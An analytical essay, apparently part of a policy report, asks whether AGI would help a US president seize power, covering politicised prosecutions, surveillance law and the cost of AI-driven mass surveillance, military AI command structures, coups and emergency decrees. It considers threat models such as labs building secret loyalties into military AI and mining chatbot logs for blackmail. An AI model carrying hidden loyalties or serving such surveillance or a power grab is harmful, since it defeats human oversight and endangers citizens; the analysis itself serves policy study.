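The case of David Hearn shows how a president may respond when prosecutors back down. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted Hearn for damaging the lining of the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. Within a month they concluded that a contractor's botched work had caused the damage and that no crime had occurred. The president publicly demanded that they revive the case, partly because of Hearn's politics, and mused about firing the US attorney. In *United States v. David C. Hearn* (2026), Judge Todd Edelman wrote that an ordinary dismissal, which would let prosecutors charge Hearn again, would not account for such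 exceptional circumstances.

John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, is the first high-profile Trump critic whom the Justice Department has successfully prosecuted in the president's second term, according to ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026). He pleaded guilty in June 2026 to keeping classified information, which he had sent to his wife and daughter from personal email accounts. Prosecutors asked for five years in prison, but on 4 December a judge sentenced him to six months.

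Bolton had done what prosecutors accused him of, and the evidence was strong. Most of the other cases failed because they were weak, badly prepared or both. AI could have corrected Halligan's paperwork, but it could not have made her appointment valid or Hearn guilty of damage a contractor caused. It would make a bigger difference by searching every critic's records for a real offence. Grand jurors have little reason to reject a well-documented charge, and *Armstrong* is little help to a guilty defendant. The record since 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

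How much weaker it becomes depends on how many critics have committed a provable offence. Nobody has measured how often people commit federal felonies, despite the title of the lawyer Harvey Silverglate's 2009 book on vague federal laws, *Three Felonies a Day*. Many federal crimes require prosecutors to prove intent, which they can't do with a mortgage form alone.

### What police and immigration officers already use

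Police forces mostly use generative AI for paperwork. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, a product that turns a camera's audio into a draft police report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft, so a defence lawyer could not tell which words were the officer's. California has since passed a law that requires police to disclose AI-written reports and keep the first draft. In a November 2025 opinion on immigration raids in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write his use-of-force report from a short description and some images. She thought this might explain why the agents' reports did not match the videos.

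Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) goes further by using AI to help find people. In April 2025 it gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. According to the contract documents, the system should help ICE choose whom to arrest and follow each case through to deportation. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems, published in January 2026, lists Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces, and a Palantir tool that summarizes tips from the public. These tools draw on large collections of personal data.

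The bottleneck in the worked example constrains immigration enforcement much less. Deportation is a civil matter, so there is no grand jury or trial jury, and the government does not have to provide a lawyer. ICE officers can sign their own arrest warrants. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, which fired dozens of them in 2025. The main remaining limits are the numbers of agents and detention beds, and Congress provided $45 billion for detention in July 2025. A president could use deportation against foreign students, journalists and researchers, including many who work at AI labs, but not against citizens.

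### Would AI lawyers restore the balance?

One objection is that defendants will have AI too. A public defender with a hundred clients may gain more from it than a well-staffed prosecutor's office. AI could search public records for the comparable cases required under *Armstrong* and read every page of evidence the government hands over. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants people facing government action to have a right to AI as capable as the government's.

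This would help most in court. If cheap legal work led even 10% of the 60,000 defendants to insist on a trial, the courts would face 6,000 trials but could hold only 1,400. Federal law generally requires a trial to start within 70 days, with many exceptions, so judges might have to dismiss some cases.

But a defendant's AI can't compel a witness to talk by offering immunity, and it can't get the defendant released while the case is pending. It may also create evidence for the prosecution. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could use documents a fraud defendant had made with Anthropic's Claude, because Claude was not his lawyer and he had consulted it on his own. Later rulings or new laws could change that. Even then, a government facing too many trials could drop some of its drug cases and keep prosecuting its critics.

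## Surveillance authority and the cost of watching everyone

A president has to find his critics before he can prosecute them. He also has to find the people planning protests and the officers likely to refuse orders. To do this, his government needs data about people, which it must either hold itself or compel others to hand over, and it needs the power to act on what it learns. Companies already hold a great deal of data. Phone networks record where their customers sleep, and AI labs store users' conversations about their marriages, illnesses and politics. But only a state can demand other people's records on its own authority or lawfully send officers to someone's door.

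### Warrants, subpoenas and security letters

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Officers usually need a warrant to search a home, a phone or an email account, and a judge must first find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime there. The warrant must specify what the officers are looking for, so they can't collect a whole city's email and search it for evidence of any crime.

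Subpoenas are easier because many agencies can issue them without a judge, who reviews one only if someone objects. The Supreme Court ruled in the 1970s that people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for records they share with a business, such as the phone numbers they dial, so officials can get many records by subpoena. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had sent Google, Meta and other companies hundreds of such subpoenas for the names behind accounts that criticized ICE or reported where its agents were. The department withdrew some after account holders challenged them in court.

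A company can't hand over data it didn't keep. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that when a grand jury subpoenaed the encrypted messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the account's creation time and last connection date.

In national security investigations, the FBI can also send a national security letter, a kind of subpoena that usually forbids the company to tell its customer. The letters cover phone, bank and credit records but not the contents of messages. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, shows that the FBI sent between about 8,900 and 11,200 letters a year from 2023 to 2025. The FBI can't use them to collect records in bulk, and an employee currently has to explain why each request is relevant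 to an open investigation. No judge has to read these explanations, and AGI could draft thousands of plausible ones in an afternoon.

### Section 702 has lapsed, but the collection continues

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let intelligence agencies compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approved the procedures once a year, and the agencies did not need an order for each target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. When a target writes to an American, the agencies get that message too. The FBI can search the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

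Section 702 of FISA expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the surveillance court had approved new procedures in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay valid until they run out. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, dates the approval to 17 March, which gives the agencies until March 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Six days before the law expired, two Republican Senate committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If the president signed one, he would be claiming a power that Congress had allowed to lapse.

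Some opposition to renewal came from doubts about who would use the power. In the spring Trump chose Bill Pulte, the housing regulator behind the mortgage referrals, to lead ODNI temporarily. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for the law then collapsed, though it has since partly recovered. Supporters now hope to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) quotes Representative Jim Himes, a leading Democratic supporter, warning that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

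The agencies have a real interest in keeping Section 702. The government has said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from it. But Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former top lawyer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk".

The main dispute is whether the government needs a warrant for searches about Americans. In February 2025 a federal judge became the first to rule that the FBI generally does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, and the case is on appeal. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. ODNI attributes the low recent numbers largely to tighter controls and to agents' caution about new rules that Congress passed in 2024.

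Those rules assume that an agent types in something that identifies an American. An AI system could instead read the whole collection and list everyone who seems likely to organize a protest, without starting from anyone's name. It is unclear whether the current approval rules, or the warrant that reformers want, would apply to a request like that.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

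Officials can avoid some of these rules by buying data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer had been, in that case 127 days of location data (Techdirt, *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*, 2026). But phone apps and advertising networks collect similar data and sell it to data brokers, and the government maintains that it can buy the data from them without a warrant.

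In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked FBI Director Kash Patel to promise not to buy Americans' location data. Patel replied under oath that the bureau does "purchase commercially available information" (FedScoop, 2026). This reversed what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023 (Washington Times, 2026). Wyden said the practice violates the Fourth Amendment, while Senator Tom Cotton defended it.

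The public knows little about how much data the police buy. ODNI published its first report on the spy agencies' purchases in September 2026, but Sherman (2026) points out in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that federal law enforcement has made no comparable disclosure. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never passed it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks Congress to close this loophole because AI makes bulk data far more revealing.

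Data brokers also sell to companies, so a lab could buy much of the same information, but it could not add tax returns, immigration files or police records. In March 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to share their unclassified records with one another, which would make it easier for the government to combine all of these.

### Conversations in public

The Fourth Amendment protects what people can reasonably expect to keep private. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that this protection covered a man talking in a closed phone booth, but said it does not cover what someone knowingly exposes to the public. A loud conversation on a busy pavement probably counts as exposed, since any passer-by could overhear it. The federal wiretapping law similarly protects face-to-face conversation only where the speaker can reasonably expect that nobody is recording it.

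In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei concludes that the government could probably record every public conversation in the country without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the "attitude and loyalties of many or most citizens". He suggests new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, in response.

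He is not a lawyer, and the courts might well disagree with him. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court reasoned that months of location records reveal far more about a person than occasional sightings in the street. A year of someone's remarks would reveal even more. But the Court also said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans use their rights to speech and assembly, with an exception for authorized law enforcement.

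A court ruling might also come too late to matter. The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after the attacks of September 2001, but no appeals court ruled the programme unlawful until 2015.

### From informers to tokens

Whatever the law says, a government that wants to watch everyone has always needed a huge number of people to do it. The best-known attempt is East Germany's. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs' estimate, 189,000 informers. That was one officer or informer for every 59 of the country's roughly 16.4 million people. At the same ratio, a country of 330 million would need 5.6 million, more than four times as many as serve full-time in the US armed forces.

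Even the Stasi heard only a fraction of what people said. Matthias Mehl and colleagues (2007) had students wear small recorders and estimated that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. At that rate, the 330 million people in the United States would speak 5.3 trillion words a day. Someone who read transcripts at 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through 120,000 words, so the government would need 44 million readers working every day of the year, or about a quarter of the American workforce.

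A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens, so the whole country's speech comes to roughly 7 trillion tokens a day. In 2025 Google and OpenAI each charged ten cents for a small model to read a million tokens. The table uses that price for the first reading and assumed prices for the rest.

| Task | Daily amount and price | Cost per year |
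|---|---|---|
| Read everything once with a cheap model | 7 trillion tokens at $0.10 per million | $260 million |
| Write a short note on each person | 33 billion tokens at $0.40 per million | $5 million |
| Reread the most suspicious 1% with a better model | 70 billion tokens at $5 per million | $130 million |

The total is about $400 million a year, or a little over a dollar per person. The United States spends more than $70 billion a year on its national intelligence programme. The estimate is probably too high, because young children talk less than students and a larger study in 2025 found that people speak fewer than 13,000 words a day.

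These figures cover reading but not recording or transcription. To capture all that speech, a government would need microphones everywhere people talk, or control of their phones. At four cents per hour of audio, a low commercial price in 2025, transcription would cost about $8.6 billion a year, more than twenty times as much as the reading. Emails, posts and chatbot conversations are much easier targets than speech because they are already text and are stored on company servers.

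A second problem is error. If the cheap model wrongly flagged 1% of the population, it would flag 3.3 million innocent people every day. If the better model then cleared 99 out of 100 of them, 33,000 would remain, and about 4,000 officers, a small force by the Stasi's standards, could spend an hour on each. An honest counterterrorism agency would find that many false alarms unworkable, but a president who wanted to frighten his opponents might not mind them.

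AI removes the need for millions of people willing to read the surveillance material, and the model need not be very advanced. Anthropic has refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance, but a government could do the first reading with a free downloadable model that no company could withdraw.

### What AI can already infer

In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Robin Staab and colleagues gave several language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as where each person lived and how much they earned. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The researchers estimated that it did the task 240 times as fast as a person, at a hundredth of the cost.

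In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tried to identify the people behind pseudonyms. They tested their system on accounts whose true matches they already knew, such as users of the forum Hacker News who had been linked to LinkedIn profiles. The system picked out likely candidates, and then a model reasoned about which one fitted. In the best case, it found 68% of the true matches, and nine out of ten of its answers were right. Older methods found almost none of the matches. People who write a lot online are easier to trace than people who rarely post, so a government could not expect the same success with the whole population.

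Governments have begun to use such tools. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

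### Does surveillance reduce protest?

The best evidence that AI surveillance helps a government stay in control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts with news-based records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial-recognition AI the next quarter. To check that unrest caused the purchases, the economists looked at unrest that followed from the weather, which affects whether people protest but has nothing to do with police budgets.

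Weather that usually brought people onto the streets produced less unrest in areas of China that had already bought more surveillance technology, which suggests that the systems worked. The firms that won the contracts also developed more new software afterwards, including products for private customers, so buying tools for repression appears to have helped China's AI industry too.

The study supports the idea that surveillance makes unrest less likely, but news reports miss many Chinese protests, and censors may have worked harder in the areas with more surveillance. The police could also have changed their tactics at the same time in ways the contracts don't reveal. Facial recognition only identifies who was in a crowd, so the study can't show what would happen if AI also read everyone's messages. It also can't show how such tools would work in a country with free elections and independent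 courts.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu (2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they adopted digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while the provision of public goods fell. He argues that a government that can identify its real opponents has less need to buy off everyone else. The rise in security spending suggests that these governments still needed people to act on the information the systems collected.

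A government can know about opposition and still fail to stop it. The Stasi watched the protests of 1989 grow, and on 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past police and soldiers who had prepared to break up the march. The local authorities let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite surveillance cameras. Police then used phone data and facial recognition to trace many of the protesters, but within weeks the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. Whether AI surveillance could keep a ruler in power for decades depends partly on who would make the arrests.

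### What the labs know

One could object that labs may soon know more about the public than any spy agency. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and many tell them things they have told nobody else. The conversations are already text, tied to an account and often to a payment card. A lab's executives would not need a warrant to search them for the secrets of judges, generals and members of Congress. They could then blackmail these officials without an army, though doing so would be a crime. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until 1972, kept files on politicians' private lives, and several presidents were reluctant to dismiss him.

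This objection seems right about holding data, and it weakens any version of the stacking argument that rests on how much a government knows. It is weaker on the other two powers. A government can use a warrant to demand users' conversations from a lab, and in October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. OpenAI can't demand files from the NSA or Google. A president could in principle obtain and combine records from every lab, while each lab's executives would have only their own lab's records.

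Labs also have few ways to act openly on what they learn. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over violent conversations and decided not to alert the police. The following February she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI could have warned the police, but it could not have searched her home or taken her guns itself. A lab could secretly use what it learns for blackmail, but that would work only while the victims kept quiet, and any of them could go to a prosecutor.

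A lab can protect its users from both its own executives and the government by storing less of their data, but courts can limit this. In May 2025, a judge hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves.

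## Armed force under a single command

A president who wants to close a legislature or defy a court may need soldiers as well as prosecutors and spies, and he already commands the military. The US armed forces have about 1.3 million full-time members and a budget of nearly $1 trillion a year. The Army owns ammunition factories that contractors run, and the Defense Production Act lets the government require manufacturers to fill its orders before those of other customers. A president can buy autonomous weapons openly through the normal budget, while someone inside a lab would have to build or hijack an armed force, largely in secret.

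A leader also has a respectable reason to demand that military robots obey him. Democracies put elected civilians in charge of the army so that generals can't set policy, and robots that ignored an elected president's lawful orders would be dangerous too. The hard part is deciding which orders the robots should refuse.

### Two masters and no rule for conflicts

Forethought's coup report calls a command structure flawed when military AI gives too much weight to one person's orders. It gives the example of robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict. This gap could go unnoticed for years because most orders are lawful. If a president then gave an unlawful order, the robots' response would depend on how their training carried over to a situation nobody had tested.

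Under the US military's Manual for Courts-Martial, human soldiers must presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, for example because it directs them to commit a crime. Enlisted soldiers also swear to obey the president's orders, while officers swear only to support the Constitution and carry out the duties of their office. Developers could build the same presumption of lawfulness into military AI, but it favours obedience in doubtful cases, and a president attempting a power grab would have lawyers to make his orders look doubtful rather than plainly illegal.

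Something like this happened in Los Angeles in June 2025, after President Trump sent troops there in response to protests against immigration raids. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025), the troops' training slides listed twelve kinds of police work that the law forbade them to do. Their superiors then told them orally that a constitutional exception allowed four of the twelve, including crowd control and traffic control. The instruction came from the top of the Defense Department, which put it in writing only later. An Army representative also coached federal agencies to ask for "protection" instead of "security" when they requested troops. The trial produced no evidence that any soldier had reported a violation. In September Judge Charles Breyer rejected the supposed exception and ruled that the deployment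 had broken the law.

An AI system trained to follow the law would have received the same advice from the same department. To refuse, it would have had to follow its own reading of the law instead of the Pentagon's, almost three months before a judge rejected the Pentagon's reading.

Forethought's report acknowledges this difficulty. Today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for checking that those instructions are legal. Without operators, the systems would sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insists is lawful, and many people would be reluctant to trust them with that decision. Davidson adds in the AXRP interview that current law might allow the government to program military robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief.

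The report also suggests designs that depend less on the machines' judgement. Junior officers could each command a small group of systems, so that a general or president could direct a large force only through them. Alternatively, several officials could be required to approve any order for a large force to act together, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Either design keeps people in the chain of command whose refusal would matter, but slows the force down. A president could object, perhaps correctly in a war, that an enemy with faster machines would win.

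### How few soldiers a coup needs

A president would not have to automate the whole army to seize power if Forethought's report is right that a few battalions have been enough when other forces stayed out. The history of coups mostly supports the report's claim. In May 1961, Park Chung-hee took Seoul with about 3,500 soldiers from a South Korean army of roughly 600,000. The American general commanding allied forces there wanted loyal troops to put down the coup, but President Yun Po-sun would not risk a civil war. Park ruled until his assassination in 1979.

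A small force can also lose badly. In July 2016, 8,651 members of the Turkish military joined a coup attempt, about 1.5% of the total by the military's count. They had tanks and fighter jets. President Erdoğan appealed to the public in a video call on live television, crowds filled the streets, and most commanders stayed loyal. The attempt had largely collapsed by morning. The plotters had more than twice as many soldiers as Park and a larger share of the army, so numbers can't explain why he won and they lost. The behaviour of everyone else explains more, as Singh's account of coups would predict. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts, of which almost exactly half succeeded.

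Most of this research concerns officers who rebel against a government. A president attempting a self-coup already commands the army, and the units he doesn't deploy will probably stay in their barracks unless someone persuades them that his orders are unlawful. A small automated force could therefore be more useful to him than to a rebel colonel. Yoon also had lawful command, but he failed partly because some of the soldiers he sent were slow and half-hearted. A few battalions of obedient robots would have solved that problem if they could do the work.

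### Soldiers in American cities

In the US, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. An Army robot would presumably count as part of the Army, so prosecutors could charge whoever ordered it to do police work. But prosecutions under the Act are almost unheard of, and the prosecutors who would bring them work for the president.

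The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* explains its three provisions. The first lets a state ask for troops to suppress an insurrection against its government. The second lets the president send troops without a request if he "considers" that rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The third covers domestic violence and conspiracies that obstruct federal law or deprive people of their civil rights. President George H. W. Bush used the Act during the 1992 Los Angeles riots, at the governor's request. Its wording leaves much to the president's judgement, and the Trump administration argues that courts may not review his decision at all.

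In Los Angeles, Trump used a narrower law instead of the Insurrection Act. It lets a president take control of a state's National Guard, whose part-time soldiers normally answer to the governor. He called up about 4,000 Guard soldiers and sent about 700 Marines. Through mid-July, troops accompanied immigration authorities on about three-quarters of their operations in and around the city. More than 300 troops supported a drug raid in Mecca, California, over 140 miles away, where there was no specific threat.

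Trump used the same law to call up Guard members for Portland and Chicago. One of its conditions is that the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. In December 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in the Chicago case that he probably had not met this condition. The majority read "regular forces" as the full-time military, so Trump would have to show that the military could not enforce the law even where it was legally allowed to try. The Posse Comitatus Act rarely allows it to. The administration argued that the Act did not apply, because guarding federal buildings and staff is not "executing the laws". Five of the justices replied that, if so, a statute about executing the laws could not authorize the deployment either.

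Trump then withdrew the Guard from all three cities but said troops would return, possibly in greater strength, if crime rose again (JURIST, *Trump pulls National Guard out of Chicago, Los Angeles, and Portland*, 2026). In October 2026, 16 months after the troops arrived in Los Angeles and long after they had left, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the call-up there had probably been illegal as well (*Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump's National Guard Deployment to LA Was Unlawful*, 2026). The law professor Ilya Somin welcomes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (2026) because it confirms that courts can review such orders and owe the president only limited deference.

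Washington, D.C., matters more for a power grab, because Congress and the Supreme Court sit there. The president's legal position is also strongest there, since the city has no governor and its Guard answers to him. Trump sent troops to the city in August 2025 on what he described as a crime-fighting mission. ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026) reports that the force peaked at about 5,000 and that the administration has extended the deployment until January 2029, past the next presidential election. A trial judge ruled the deployment illegal in November 2025, but an appeals court let the troops stay while it considered the case and said Trump might succeed in arguing that he "possesses a unique power" to mobilize the Guard there.

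These rulings would do less to restrain a president with an automated army. The Supreme Court limited presidents' power to borrow soldiers from the states, which he would no longer need to do. The Posse Comitatus Act would still apply, but he could invoke the Insurrection Act, which the Chicago ruling did not address. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, calls the laws on using troops at home outdated and open to abuse.

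Robots would also make it easier for a president to use troops at home. In the Chicago case, the administration itself told the Supreme Court that full-time soldiers were poorly suited to the job because they train to fight foreign enemies and lack the Guard's local ties. *A Year Later* (Angeloni and Tremitiere, 2026) describes a report warning that such deployments lead to escalation and disillusionment. Robots would lack local ties too, but they would not become disillusioned.

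### What weapons can do without people

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The 2023 version does not ban them, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new types before development and again before deployment. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, which makes it much easier to change than a law.

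Some weapons have met this definition for decades. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy began installing on its ships around 1980, can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew turns it on. Many newer systems automate flying more than fighting. Two uncrewed jets designed to accompany human fighter pilots made their first flights in 2025. In Ukraine, some drones can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to their pilot.

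The Pentagon's Replicator programme was meant to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but it had delivered only hundreds by then. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons.

"Uncrewed" weapons also need a lot of people. The Air Force estimated in 2011 that it took about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. AGI could replace the pilots and the analysts who watch the video, but someone would still have to fuel, arm, repair and transport the aircraft. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with drones and ground robots and no infantry, but soldiers controlled the machines remotely. A robot that could search a building, guard its entrance for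 a week and fix its own faults would be a much bigger advance than these remotely controlled machines.

Armed force is likely to be one of the last coercive powers that AGI strengthens. Prosecution and surveillance consist largely of reading and writing, which AI already does well. Militaries also tend to automate first in the air and at sea, where there are few obstacles, but a president who wants to close a legislature needs someone on the ground to hold the building. For some time after AGI arrives, he would probably still depend on willing soldiers, and on the mechanics and drivers who support them.

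That period could be short. Forethought's report expects AI researchers to speed up weapons design enormously, although building the factories would take longer than designing the weapons. Even before robots replace the infantry, AGI could take over military planning and legal review, so fewer officers would see an unlawful order before it reached the troops.

### Who else might control the machines

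Officers might block systems that bypass them. They help set the requirements for new weapons and run many of the tests, and they would lose influence if the president no longer needed them. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, built up a guard regiment that answered to him instead of the army. Resentment of the regiment helped turn officers against him, and they overthrew him in 1966.

American officers have resisted in smaller ways. In Los Angeles, Major General Scott Sherman objected to a plan for an operation in MacArthur Park on Father's Day, when the park would be crowded. A Homeland Security official questioned his loyalty to the country. The operation went ahead three weeks later, with the soldiers stationed outside the park. But a president can replace officers who object. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the top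 lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

Another safeguard would be to give rival services separate systems. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups were more likely to fail where rulers kept some armed forces outside the regular army's command, although creating a new force could provoke officers into attempting a coup. The US services already buy many of their own weapons, and Forethought's report recommends that several independent AI projects supply the military. Separate systems would help against a rebellious general or a supplier that had tampered with its products, but much less against a president, who commands every service. The rulers De Bruin studied used rival forces to protect themselves, and Forethought's report warns that a head of state could abuse military purchasing to build a personal guard.

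Suppliers are a bigger problem for the stacking argument. A president whose army runs on a company's software may control it less fully than he thinks. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and he refused. Ukraine knew that he had refused, but a president might not know if a lab had built a secret loyalty into the systems it sold him. Forethought's report points out that a lab far ahead of its rivals might be the only one with enough expertise to vet its own AI. In that case automation would move power from officers to the lab's leaders, and the president would be in command only formally.

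A government could reduce this dependence by buying from several labs or by running its own AGI project. In a government project, the people who build the army's AI would work for the person who commands the army. One reason to keep AGI development private is that an independent supplier can refuse to build an army that obeys only the president. The weapons a state already owns are not a reason, because the president commands the armed forces whoever builds the AI.

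## Emergency decrees and the appearance of legality

Soldiers and prosecutors who refuse an order usually do so because they think it is illegal. A president can avoid some of these refusals by declaring an emergency, which can make an otherwise illegal order legal. Emergency powers are extra powers that a constitution or a law gives the government for a crisis, such as a war, an epidemic or a flood. They are useful because a parliament may take weeks to pass a law. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, about 90% of the world's constitutions provide for them.

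Emergency decrees matter to the stacking argument because a head of state, unlike the head of a lab, can use them to take the early steps of a power grab lawfully, or with enough legal cover that officials go along. An officer who would refuse to close a newspaper just because the president told him to might do it under a published decree that cites a statute.

### What a declaration unlocks

The US Constitution has no general emergency clause. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* explains that the framers left it out because they knew leaders could use emergencies as a pretext for taking power. Congress created emergency powers by statute instead. In 1973 a Senate committee counted 470 such provisions and found that the country had been in a declared emergency since 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended powers under the old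 declarations and set rules for new ones.

The Act does not define an emergency. The president declares one, names the statutes he plans to use and notifies Congress. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center counts 137 statutory provisions that a declaration can make available (*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, 2025). Some concern farming, while others allow the president to take over or shut down communications facilities, control domestic transport, or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval.

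An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it by issuing a short notice. Congress can end it sooner, but this is much harder than it was under the original 1976 Act, which let the two houses end an emergency by themselves. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't make decisions of this kind without presenting them to the president, so Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which he can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. When Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued, as the Brennan Center notes. The Act lets any member force a vote, but House leaders had blocked every attempt to end his second-term emergencies by October 2025, according to Goitein.

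Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of that term, while Biden declared 11 in four years. Goitein argues that none of the nine was a necessary response to a real emergency and that most served to bypass Congress. The Brennan Center campaigns for tighter limits on these powers, but she criticizes presidents of both parties, and faults Biden for trying to cancel student debt under an emergency law after Congress had failed to act.

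Two laws are especially relevant to AI. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from abroad can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not require a declared emergency. Biden used it in 2023 to make labs report on their largest training runs, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic. It is unclear whether a president could use it to make a lab retrain a model to obey him.

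### A year of unlawful tariffs

In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and taxed almost all imports at 10% or more. The act allows the president to "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs, and no president had used it to impose them before.

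On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the majority found no other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The three dissenters considered tariffs an ordinary way to regulate imports.

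Chief Justice Roberts added that emergency statutes should not be read more broadly than other statutes, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. He quoted a 1952 opinion warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The Court did not decide whether the trade deficit was an emergency. Judges have historically been reluctant to second-guess emergency declarations, and the government argued that they had no power to review this one.

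The ruling was a defeat for the president, but it came late. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but left them in force during the appeals, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. By the time of the ruling, the government had collected over $130 billion from them. Within hours of the ruling, it imposed replacement tariffs under another law, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law caps tariffs at 15% and 150 days, so the president lost much of the freedom he had claimed.

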